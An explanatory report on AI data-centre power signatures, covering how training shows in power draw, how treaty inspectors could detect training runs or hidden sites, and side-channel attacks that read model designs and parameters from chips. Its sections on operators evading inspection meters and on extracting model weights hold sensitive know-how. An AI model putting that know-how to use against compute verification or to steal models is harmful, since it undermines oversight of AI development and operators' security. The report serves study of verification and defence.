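# Data-centre power signatures: masking them against spies or exposing them to treaty inspectors

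## What a data centre's power draw shows, and why two parties want opposite things

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. Those that serve artificial intelligence (AI) hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 of them and a supply of 150 megawatts (MW). AI chips use more power when they calculate than when they wait for data, and they account for most of a site's consumption, so the site's electricity use rises and falls with its work. The pattern of that use over time is the site's power signature. It is a side channel, a physical by-product of computation (such as current, heat, radio emission or sound) that lets an outsider learn something about the computation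 without access to the machines.

A foreign intelligence service might use a data centre's power draw to learn what a rival lab is training, and when. An inspector, the outside party that checks compliance with an agreement, might use it to confirm that a site respects a compute limit, an agreed ceiling on the amount or kind of AI computation a party may run. The operator, the lab or company that runs the data centre, wants to keep the spy from learning anything but may have agreed to let the inspector check. Masking, meaning any measure that removes, flattens or covers a power signature, can hinder both the spy and the inspector.

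### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity arrives at a large site at thousands of volts and reaches the processors at about one volt. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. The utility delivers power at around 13,800 volts to an on-site substation, which lowers the voltage and feeds the switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that route power and protect the circuits. The current then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which use batteries to keep the computers running during a grid fault until generators start. Distribution units split the power by floor or row, and branch circuits carry it to the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. A rack of ordinary servers peaked at around 30 kilowatts, while an AI rack now draws more than 100.

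At the Meta site, power flows through main switchboards of about 3 MW each, then intermediate switchboards, then panels rated at 197.5 kW, before reaching racks of 36 AI chips.

Storage can sit at nearly any of these stages, as a large battery at the substation, the UPS, batteries in or beside the racks, or capacitors in a rack's power shelf. Its position matters for metering because a battery smooths the current only on its grid side. Jensen and colleagues criticise site-level batteries for leaving the swings in all the wiring between the racks and the substation. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, calculate that a 1 MW rack on today's usual 48-volt supply would carry about 20,000 amperes, which is why designers are moving to 800 volts of direct current. That change removes conversion stages between the chips and the grid, and lets storage respond faster to changes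 in the racks' power draw.

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) marks four points along this chain where engineers take readings: software counters on the computers, the rack, the main switchboard and the grid connection. The software counters are of little use to an inspector who does not trust the operator, because the operator controls them. The other three points suit an off-chip meter, a sensor physically separate from the AI chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a clamp around an input cable.

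Metering closer to the chips gives more detail but takes more effort. The Meta site has five buildings with four halls each and three main switchboards per hall, so full coverage would take 60 meters at the switchboards or roughly 2,300 at the racks of AI chips, compared with one or a few at the grid connection. Readings at the grid connection are the easiest to get but the hardest to interpret, because they combine the power drawn by the chips with that used for cooling, storage and networking. Cheerla and Yogarathnam warn that a drop in workload and a switch to backup power can look identical there.

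### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on a body of data until the model performs well. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) reports that a large training run takes days or weeks of continuous work. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. Inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests.

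Power draw rises and falls regularly during training because the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the cycle. Each chip, or group of chips, runs its own share of a batch of data forward through the model to get predictions. It then works backward to calculate gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. During these two steps the arithmetic units are busy and the chip runs close to its maximum rated power. Next the chips exchange their gradients and average them, so that every copy of the model receives the same update. Much of the arithmetic hardware idles during the exchange, and power falls. No chip can begin the next iteration until the exchange is complete, so they all wait for the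 slowest one. This cycle of high and low power, called the iteration cadence, repeats about once a second.

"About once a second" covers a fairly wide band. Ko and Zhu model training at between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second (hertz, Hz). Choukse and colleagues found that the energy of the swings in a production job was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and report that some jobs swing only once every tens of seconds. In a yearlong record of a grid area with data centres, the utility Dominion found a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every two and a half seconds. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, it was at first mistaken for a grid stability problem.

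Estimates of the depth of the swing differ even more. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, a fall of 80%. Ko and Zhu use an average fall of 30%, with the high-power phase filling 55 to 80% of each cycle. Software probably explains part of the gap, because engineers try to overlap communication with calculation, and the better they do this, the shallower the dip.

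The cadence is visible from outside the building because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If *N* chips each swing by an amount *a* in step, the total swings by *N* × *a*. If they swing independently, the total typically fluctuates by only about √*N* × *a*. For 50,000 chips, the total swings by 50,000 × *a* when they are in step and by roughly 224 × *a* when they are not.

Power draw during inference is mostly random. Kimpson and colleagues describe a server that handles each request with a short burst of heavy computation to read the prompt, followed by a longer stretch in which it generates the answer piece by piece. Requests join and leave the queue at every step, so there is no fixed rhythm, and independent copies of the model are not synchronised. However, a bulk job that runs a long list of inputs through a model can repeat regularly enough to resemble training.

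### Three timescales

The signal divides by speed, and the speed decides both what it shows and where a meter can pick it up.

| Timescale | What produces it | Where a meter can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Days | A run starts, continues or stops | Anywhere, including the grid connection |
| Seconds | The iteration cadence of synchronous training | Rack, switchboard or grid connection, unless storage has flattened it first |
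| Thousands of cycles a second and above | Individual operations on the chips | Close to the chips |

Over days, the load steps up when a large run begins and stays high until it ends. Weather also affects the reading, so a change in total power does not always mean a change in computing. In summer, the cooling at Meta's site needed more power than its planners had allowed for, at least for short intervals.

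Over seconds, the cadence dominates the power draw, with irregular dips when a run saves its progress or recovers from a fault. A meter has to be fast enough to follow the cadence. The rack power supplies that Ardestani and colleagues describe report one-second averages, which Meta's systems log every few seconds. Averaging over one second almost entirely cancels a cycle that repeats once a second. Even if an operator hands over its ordinary records, they may therefore show almost nothing of the cadence.

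The fastest variations come from single steps of the calculation, such as one matrix multiplication or one transfer between chips. Ko and Zhu place them below a millisecond. A chip can change its power within microseconds, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that its power supply holds the input current for one or two cycles of the mains, so facility-level changes take about 50 milliseconds at the quickest. Measuring the fastest variations therefore requires a sensor on or near the equipment. A spy would find this much harder to place than a tap on a power line, and it would be much more intrusive for an inspector to request.

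Power fluctuations at frequencies between the cadence and the fast traces can come from either the computing or the electrical equipment. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) mentions fluctuations at 5 to 30 Hz inside the high-power phase of training. But Dominion traced an oscillation near 14.7 Hz to the input stage of a facility's UPS units, not to any workload, so a regular pattern in the power draw is not by itself evidence of a regular computation.

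### What an inspector needs to know

An inspector with a compute limit to check faces three separate questions, and power readings bear on them very unevenly.

*What kind of work ran?* An agreement might let a site serve a model to users but not train a new one. The cadence of the power draw is the natural evidence, since it distinguishes synchronous training from most inference.

Limits on training usually cap the number of operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold in FLOP, the count of basic arithmetic steps, and notes that the largest models of 2024 had taken about 10²⁵ of them. An inspector can learn little about this count from the cadence of the power draw. The total energy is more useful, because computation equals energy multiplied by the operations the chips perform per joule. But that ratio varies between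 chips, and by Meta's figures its newer ones do twice as much work per watt as the previous generation. The ratio also varies with a chip's settings. Meta projected that lowering the power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce performance by 5% and power by 16.7%, which gives 14% more computation per joule. An inspector who knows the energy but not the chips or their settings can estimate the computation only roughly.

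*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking for undeclared data centres as a separate task from accounting for everything that runs at known ones. A power meter at a declared site cannot help with this task. Finding a hidden site takes other evidence, such as satellite images, customs records, informants or unexplained demand on the grid.

### One site, two demands

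A hypothetical site running the 50,000-chip job above, with a load that moves by 28 MW in every iteration, would first have difficulty with its utility. Southern Company, in the United States, caps the swings of a facility's load at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. If the site's load were a regular square wave, spending equal time high and low, its main frequency component would be about 18 MW, well over the cap. Alberta's grid operator limits changes in load to 10 MW a minute, which this site would exceed in under a second.

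So the operator uses batteries, capacitors, chip settings or filler work to flatten the swings, which is called power smoothing. Some of this may be dummy load, power that the site draws only to change its signature and not for useful computation. Smoothing satisfies the utility and also pleases the lab's security staff, because anyone monitoring the supply line can no longer detect the cadence of the swings. Such leaks are a concern in the draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), protection meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

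Two years later the operator's government accepts a limit on training runs. An inspector fits a meter to the incoming cable and gets a nearly flat line, so the site could be training, serving users or running a dummy load. The flat line does not suggest bad faith, because the operator had a sound reason to install every piece of the equipment that produces it. Removing that equipment would break the grid connection agreement and reopen the leak to foreign intelligence, but while it stays in place the inspector lacks the best available sign of training.

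No treaty in force sets a compute limit, so nobody has yet had to settle such a case. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described an agreement on human control over major military decisions, but neither government has explained how it will work. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, are still exploring what the two countries could and could not do together on verification. Baker and colleagues say many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

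For now, the conflict concerns design and planning, but smoothing equipment already exists. NVIDIA offers chips with programmable ramp rates and minimum power floors, and Ardestani and colleagues report that filler work removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster's power draw. An operator who buys storage today to satisfy a utility also determines, probably unintentionally, how close to the chips a future inspector would have to place a meter.

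## What an inspector can learn from a power meter

Six studies from 2026 help estimate what an inspector could learn from a trustworthy meter on a site's supply cable, provided no battery between the meter and the chips flattens the load. The readings separate training from inference well in simulation, but they put only a loose limit on how much computation ran. For undeclared sites, the outcome depends mostly on whose meter records the site's power.

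### Following a cadence that wanders

Synchronous training produces a narrow peak in the spectrum of a site's power, the graph of how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. The peak moves, so an inspector can't rely on recording for a few minutes and looking for it. Because every chip waits for the slowest, a single overheating chip or congested link can slow a run by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours, which lowers the frequency of the peak. Over a long recording, the peak spreads out and blends into the background.

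Kimpson and colleagues borrow a remedy from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where the task is also to follow a faint tone whose pitch drifts. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculate the spectrum of each frame between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and 23 narrow frequency bands along the other. Each cell of the grid gets a contrast, the logarithm of its power divided by the median power in its frame. The tracker then looks for the path through the grid, one cell per frame, with the highest score:

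*V* = (*S* − *J*) / 36

Here *S* is the sum of the contrasts along the path, and *J* is the total number of bands by which the path moves up or down between frames. A path can bend to follow a real drift because the contrast it gains from bright cells outweighs the penalty for moving, but that penalty cancels most of what a path gains by hopping between random bright spots. The standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best of the 23³⁶ possible paths without trying each one.

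The tracker reports training if the best score passes a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would pass it. They show one inference recording, which scored 0.73.

The power data came from a model of a site, mostly Ko and Zhu's. In the model, one dominant job takes 90% of the peak AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The tracker must classify the dominant job as training or inference. It detected all 200 training runs when the cadence was steady, and 96% when the cadence wandered by 1.5 Hz, far more than it would in a healthy run. A simpler test that checks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of the steady runs, but only 59% when the cadence wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

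### The minimum meter

For this to work, the meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The averaging limit is needed because a meter that averages over *τ* seconds multiplies a swing at frequency *f* by |sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|. For a cadence of 1 Hz, that factor is 0.64 when *τ* is half a second and zero when *τ* is a full second. With one-second averages, the tracker found only 32% of runs, even at 20 readings a second.

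A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a cycle properly, so two readings a second are enough only for cadences below 1 Hz, while the simulated runs go up to 1.5 Hz. The tracker still finds the faster ones because a cycle sampled too slowly appears at a false, lower frequency, so a cadence of 1.2 Hz, for example, appears at 0.8 Hz. Some meters filter out these false signals, and an inspector using a meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need about 3.4 readings a second. An agreement that specified four or five would avoid the problem. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

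The tracker finds only about half of the runs if the wiring between the chips and the meter happens to suppress nearly all fluctuation near 1 Hz.

None of this requires unusual equipment, but an operator's existing records will often be inadequate. The rack records at the Meta site fail on both counts, as do most utilities' billing meters, which log energy every 15 minutes or every hour.

### What evasion costs

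With 288 windows a day and a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a compliant site would average nearly three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into a single test of the whole run. For each window they calculate *p*, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and convert it to a factor of 1 / (2√*p*). They multiply the factors as the day goes on and raise the alarm when the product passes 1,000. A suspicious window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an unremarkable one with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test gave three false alarms.

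They then tried eight strategies an operator might use to hide, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows. The strongest evasion they found, a variant outside those 46, hid 73% of windows. Against it, the combined test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not have helped much, because for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up on average, so this test would never have flagged them.

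This evasion makes the model learn less from the same data, though it does not slow the chips down. In a trial on a small language model, a run that used it needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, or 81% more after Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training settings to suit the evasion. That is a large expense for a company that competes on cost, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept it. The trial model had 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the penalty would be larger or smaller for a frontier model.

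### Sensors closer to the chips

Two other studies used real hardware and put the sensor much closer to the computation. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre AI chip, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training examples.

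The best clue came when the chip writes the new parameters. This step relies more on memory than on arithmetic, so the current dips briefly and its frequency spectrum changes. Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 readings a second. An inspector could use a meter slower than laboratory grade but would need access to every chip's cable, which means up to 83,000 cables at a site like Meta's.

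In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters built into NVIDIA chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, without any external sensor. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 3%.

Both teams also tested disguised training, as the table shows.

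| Study | Sensor | Test data | Result without evasion | Hardest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the site's supply | Simulated site | At least 96% of training runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs over a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Clamp on one chip's power cable | One real H200 | 97% accuracy across three classes | 48–88% of recordings, or at least 98% with an added rule |
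| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | Nine real chip models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Rahman and Tajdari's 43–87% comes from a harsh test in which the evader had a copy of an earlier version of the classifier. They detected at least 99.6% of jobs spread over several chips, as any large training run would be. Gargiulo and Kulp's four evasions reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Their added rule checks for the dip in power from the parameter update. They set its threshold on recordings they already had, and it caused some extra false alarms on recordings kept aside. Their inference samples covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers, so the probe has not been tested on the mixed load of a real service.

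A more basic weakness of the counters is that the operator's software reads them, so an operator could report invented values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings, the channel that carries them and the monitoring program from tampering. Kimpson and colleagues' site meter does not depend on that protection and needs far fewer sensors, but it is the only one of the three that has never been tested on a real load.

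### Regular loads that are not training

The tracker detects a regular cycle, which workloads other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not update a model, including an ordinary scientific program with a similar rhythm, a chip's power controller that oscillates, and inference on requests that arrive at fixed intervals. They gave the inspector several statistics from each recording and three rules for combining them. Every rule classed all five loads as training in at least 97% of cases.

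One of these appears on real hardware. A single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, showed a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz from its own power management. This would probably fade in a large site because the chips' controllers are not synchronized. The signal from bulk inference would not fade in the same way, so a company that runs a long evaluation of a finished model on thousands of chips at once could set off the alarm without breaking any rule.

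Gravitational-wave observatories handle a similar problem by listing the frequencies at which their own instruments produce noise. An inspector could compile such a list for each site, but would need access to the equipment and could no longer use the tracker to prove anything at the listed frequencies. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation, and the agreement would have to specify which explanations are acceptable.

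Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part of the simulation model themselves and have not checked it against measurements from a working service. They based the false-alarm rate on that model, so a real site could produce more false alarms. Their detection rates also do not cover training that runs outside the searched frequency band or gives up synchronous iterations. Fine-tuning and small training runs have cadences of their own, so if an agreement permits them, the inspector would also need to know how large a run is, which its cadence does not show.

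### How much work ran

A larger computation should use more energy, since every operation uses some. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this idea to derive the hidden-compute bound, *β*, which is the largest undeclared computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. The paper makes two assumptions in the inspector's favour, that the meter is perfect and that the operator really ran the declared work.

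The derivation is an energy budget for a fixed period, with these quantities:

- *E* is the total energy on the meter.
- *D* is the number of declared operations and *H* the number of hidden ones.
- *r* is the energy per declared operation, which lies somewhere between *r*₁ (lowest) and *r*₂ (highest).
- *q* is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation.
- *B* is the overhead, the energy the machine uses apart from computing, somewhere between *B*₁ and *B*₂.
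- *M* is the declared capacity, the most operations the machine could do in the period in the declared number format.

If the hidden work runs as cheaply as possible, the meter records

*E* = *rD* + *qH* + *B*

The inspector knows *E* and *D* but not *r* or *B*. An honest operator with costly operations and a high overhead could use as much as *r*₂*D* + *B*₂, so the inspector can object only to a total above that. An operator whose declared work and overhead are actually at their lowest has room to spare. Setting *r*₁*D* + *qH* + *B*₁ equal to *r*₂*D* + *B*₂ and solving for *H* gives the most hidden work the energy allows:

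*H* = [(*r*₂ − *r*₁)*D* + (*B*₂ − *B*₁)] / *q*

Dividing by *M*, and writing *u* for *D*/*M*, the share of the machine that the declared work occupies, turns this into a fraction of capacity:

*H*/*M* = *u*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*q* + (*B*₂ − *B*₁)/(*qM*)

Hidden work also needs time on the chip, and the declared work leaves at most a share 1 − *u* of the period free. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs *g* times as fast as the declared one, *H*/*M* cannot exceed *g*(1 − *u*). The bound *β* is the smaller of the energy and time limits. As *u* rises, the energy limit rises because more declared work gives more cover, while the time limit falls. The worst case for the inspector is the value of *u* at which the two limits are equal.

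What an inspector can learn then depends on how much the energy per operation can vary, which Kimpson and colleagues measured on A100 chips. The number format makes the largest difference, with the most demanding format using 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least demanding. The values being multiplied can change the energy by a factor of nearly 2. Supply voltage might change it by a further factor of 1.5, though this figure comes from published physics because the team could not control the chip's clock. They assume that the inspector can confirm the declared format, which narrows the range to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

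One A100 running for one second shows where their main result comes from. Its capacity *M* in the declared 16-bit format is 312 trillion operations, and the declared work uses 42% of that, or 131 trillion. Honest work of this size could use anywhere from 144 to 287 joules, a range of 143, and the overhead could vary by another 41. The inspector therefore cannot account for 184 joules, which is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each. In the remaining 58% of the second, the chip could do about 362 trillion operations in a faster 8-bit format, so the hidden work just fits. The hidden operations come to 1.16 times *M*.

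So a power meter, even with a check on the number format, cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in its declared format. This bound assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. To test how much work could actually be hidden, the team built pairs of runs with equal total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The dishonest runs passed the energy test while hiding up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this chip, under the conditions they measured, therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Either value is far too loose to enforce a compute limit.

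### What it takes to tighten the bound

More information brings the figure down. Kimpson and colleagues add one condition at a time, each on top of the last.

| Condition added | Hidden-compute bound |
|---|---|
| The inspector confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The inspector reruns the declared work on trusted chips and knows the clock speed of the originals | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads the team measured | 0.071 |
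| The overhead stays within the range of a chip in use, rather than a cold one | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work lets the inspector measure *r* instead of guessing it, which nearly closes the gap between *r*₁ and *r*₂. The resulting bound of 0.34 assumes a remaining difference of 0.05 picojoules between the two sets of chips. Three more A100s agreed with the original to within 2–3%, but chips from different makers could differ much more, and a difference of 0.2 picojoules would raise the bound to about 0.54. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work barely lowers the bound, which stays near 1. No trustworthy method of reading the clock speed is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might one day do it.

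The third condition is an unchecked assumption about the cheat. It raises *q* from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules on the grounds that useful AI work takes more energy than the lowest-energy operations a chip can perform. That is plausible, but the 2.53 figure comes from just two configurations of one model, and an inspector who quotes 0.059 is relying on it.

Even a share of 0.059 would allow a lot of hidden computation at a large site. If the same share held for 50,000 A100s, the hidden part could reach 10²⁵ operations in about four months. This figure only illustrates the scale, since Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound beyond one chip. At a site, the operator decides how to spread the declared work over thousands of machines, and nobody has worked out how much extra freedom that gives. The team also read energy from a counter inside the chip. A meter on the supply cable would also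 include cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the range of *B* and loosen the bound.

A power meter is much better at showing that a large synchronous run took place than at counting its operations. An inspector with a meter can therefore check a ban on large training runs at a site more easily than a cap on the number of training operations there.

### Sites that nobody declared

A third way to break an agreement is to train somewhere else, and the run can be split across several sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so ordinary network links may be enough. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) asks whether monitoring the electricity grid would reveal such sites.

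Parshall's smallest case is a site with 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, about the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group. The chips and their servers draw about 16 kW, and cooling brings the total to about 26 kW. An average American home draws 1.2 kW, so the site would stand out on a household meter. Utilities already act on much lower usage; Sacramento's, for example, gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW.

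The load is less unusual on a business meter, since about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. A training site still stands out because it runs near its peak load around the clock. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half of their peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had an average above 90% of the peak in a typical month. Readings every 15 minutes are enough to find such a profile, and about 85% of US commercial meters can take them. However, the sample is small, and its buildings draw at least about twice as much power as the site in question.

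There is a precedent at nearly the same scale. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for differences between the power entering each part of its network and the total recorded by customers' meters. Annual theft fell by more than 80%.

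A site behind a larger customer's meter is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a load of less than 20% of its host's, and counts about 235,000 US premises large enough to hide a 16-chip site on that basis. From there the only way to find one is to visit. If *k* of *N* possible hosts hide a site and inspectors visit *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

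1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ

A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 such sites to finish in two years. For a 95% chance of finding one of them in that time, inspectors would have to make about 2,650 visits a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. The US workplace safety agency makes around 30,000 a year, so even this is within reach of a large government programme. The smaller run is harder to catch, which is a problem because some draft agreements set their limits at 10²⁵ operations or lower.

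These counts assume that screening finds every site above 20% and that every visit to the right building succeeds. Parshall tested a very simple screen, which flags a lasting rise in monthly energy use, by adding a constant load to the records of 804 real meters. The screen missed 17–26% of the hosts where the site should have been noticeable. If screening misses that many and visits succeed only half the time, the number of inspections for a widely spread run roughly quadruples.

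More frequent readings help at some points in the network. Parshall added the recorded power of real training jobs to recordings from the electrical network of a university campus in California. In at least 98% of trials at the main supply of one building, a detector found the moment a 16-chip site switched on, with at most a few false alarms a week. Further up the network, the training rhythm of a site that drew on one of the three supply wires was still visible in almost every hour, but the rhythm of a site that drew evenly on all three mostly disappeared among the other loads. False alarms also rose to up to 13 times the expected number in some weeks, because the campus's own power use had changed since the calibration.

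Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more pessimistic. They judge that methods for finding hidden facilities work fairly well down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, and much worse below that. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward features. Its load of around 100 kW is ordinary for a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. A flat load does not identify a GPU facility either, since cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and paper mills have one too. They think even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if its owner made an effort to hide it.

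The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether power data can identify a facility, and show that it cannot for small ones. Parshall uses the same kind of data to shorten the list of places to visit, and leaves identification to the inspectors who go there. Parshall's method works only where inspectors can get detailed records from the utilities and enter thousands of private premises every year.

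It also works only if the records have not been falsified. Parshall limits the conclusion to domestic monitoring, where the inspector trusts the grid's own meters. In an agreement between rival states, the utilities that keep those records may answer to the government under inspection. Sites that generate their own electricity are another gap. About fifty industrial plants in the United States draw as much power as a site of 20,000 chips would, and about half of them generate their own. Parshall sets aside sites with no grid connection, which would have no utility meter to read.

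## What a spy can learn from the same signal, and how it is masked

A spy can work with much weaker evidence than an inspector. An inspector who cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's capacity cannot enforce a cap on operations, but an intelligence service can tolerate an error that large if it only wants to know whether a rival's next model will be twice or ten times the size of the last one. The service may also want secrets that no compute limit would cover, such as the model's design, its parameters or the text it processes. These secrets leak over much shorter distances, and researchers have so far recovered them only from single chips.

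### What leaks beyond the fence

A spy can tell from a site's total power when a large run begins, how long it lasts and roughly how big it is. Parshall's figures, in which 131 sites of 26 kW each need two years for 10²⁶ operations, imply that this many operations on H100 chips take about 60 gigawatt-hours. So if the load of an H100 site rises by 30 MW and stays there for twelve weeks, a spy can make a crude estimate that the run used around 10²⁶ operations. Other chips, or user requests mixed in with the training, could easily make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. The spy may not even need a sensor, because hourly meter readings copied from the utility's computers would show the same rise.

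The iteration time takes a faster reading, from a sensor on the supply line or the site's feeder cables. Dividing the length of the run by the iteration time gives the number of updates to the model. The energy of one iteration also gives a hint of the model's size, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word):

*C* ≈ 6*PT*

Here *C* is the number of operations in one iteration, *P* the number of parameters and *T* the number of tokens in the batch. One second at 30 MW is 30 megajoules, enough for about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations at Parshall's rate, so *P* × *T* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. With a batch of 8 million tokens, the model would have 290 billion parameters, and with 4 million it would have 580 billion. The spy has to guess the batch size. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *P* counts only those. This calculation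 uses round numbers, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack.

### What researchers have read from single chips

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied a spy who rents part of the same chip as the victim. Cloud companies can divide some NVIDIA chips into slices with separate memory and processors, but the slices share one set of power and temperature sensors, which any tenant can read without administrator rights. The team ran transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, on an A40 data-centre chip. They made 100 two-minute recordings of each model, reading both sensors seven times a second, and trained a classifier on most of the recordings.

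For eight public language models from four families, the classifier identified the right family 89% of the time on average. In the two families with several members, it then identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units within a layer) every time. Running a second job on the chip hardly changed how accurately it identified the family.

Seven readings a second is slow, but it was enough to tell models apart when the sensor measured only one chip. The classifier only had to choose among models it had already measured, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. A lab that trains a new design on its own chips has no co-tenants to worry about. When the team reported the leak, NVIDIA said operators should disable these readings in security-sensitive uses.

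*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented in February 2026, describes how to reconstruct a model's design from radio waves without access to the computer, even when the reconstruction program has never seen that design. Parts of a graphics chip, such as the memory clock, constantly emit radio waves. Each layer of a model reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which makes the waves stronger or weaker, much as an AM station varies the strength of its carrier wave. The team picked up these changes near 5 gigahertz with an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack. They trained their program first on logs of memory traffic, which are easy to collect in bulk, and then on a smaller set of radio recordings.

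On five consumer graphics cards and 260 unfamiliar models, the program identified the type of layer at 97.6% of time steps and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. In range tests on one card, accuracy for layer types was about 87% at five metres and 42% at seven. A concrete wall lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The program averaged only about 70% on cards from a generation it had not trained on. The researchers left models that run across several chips to future work.

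Stealing the parameters themselves is harder. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called correlation power analysis. For each possible value of a single unknown parameter, the attacker predicts how many bits inside the chip will flip when it multiplies that value by a known input. Flipping bits takes energy, so over many repetitions the predictions for the correct value match the chip's emissions better than the others do.

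The team recovered all 288 parameters in the first layer of a tiny image model by placing a probe right above the bare silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. They sped up the attack by adding up the predicted flips of threads that run in step and by combining several moments in a recording that depend on the same parameter. In one example, they could then find a parameter with about 10,000 recordings. But the attack required the team to choose the inputs, and an outsider can't normally feed chosen inputs into a language model at this level.

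In the second experiment, an antenna recorded a consumer card from one metre away, through a sheet of glass, while the card ran a language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers assumed that they already knew seven neighbouring parameters and looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in the three matrices they tried. Some information about the parameters does leak that far, but Horvath and colleagues call exploiting it "not yet practical". The tokens the model produced were much easier to count, since each one appeared as a separate burst.

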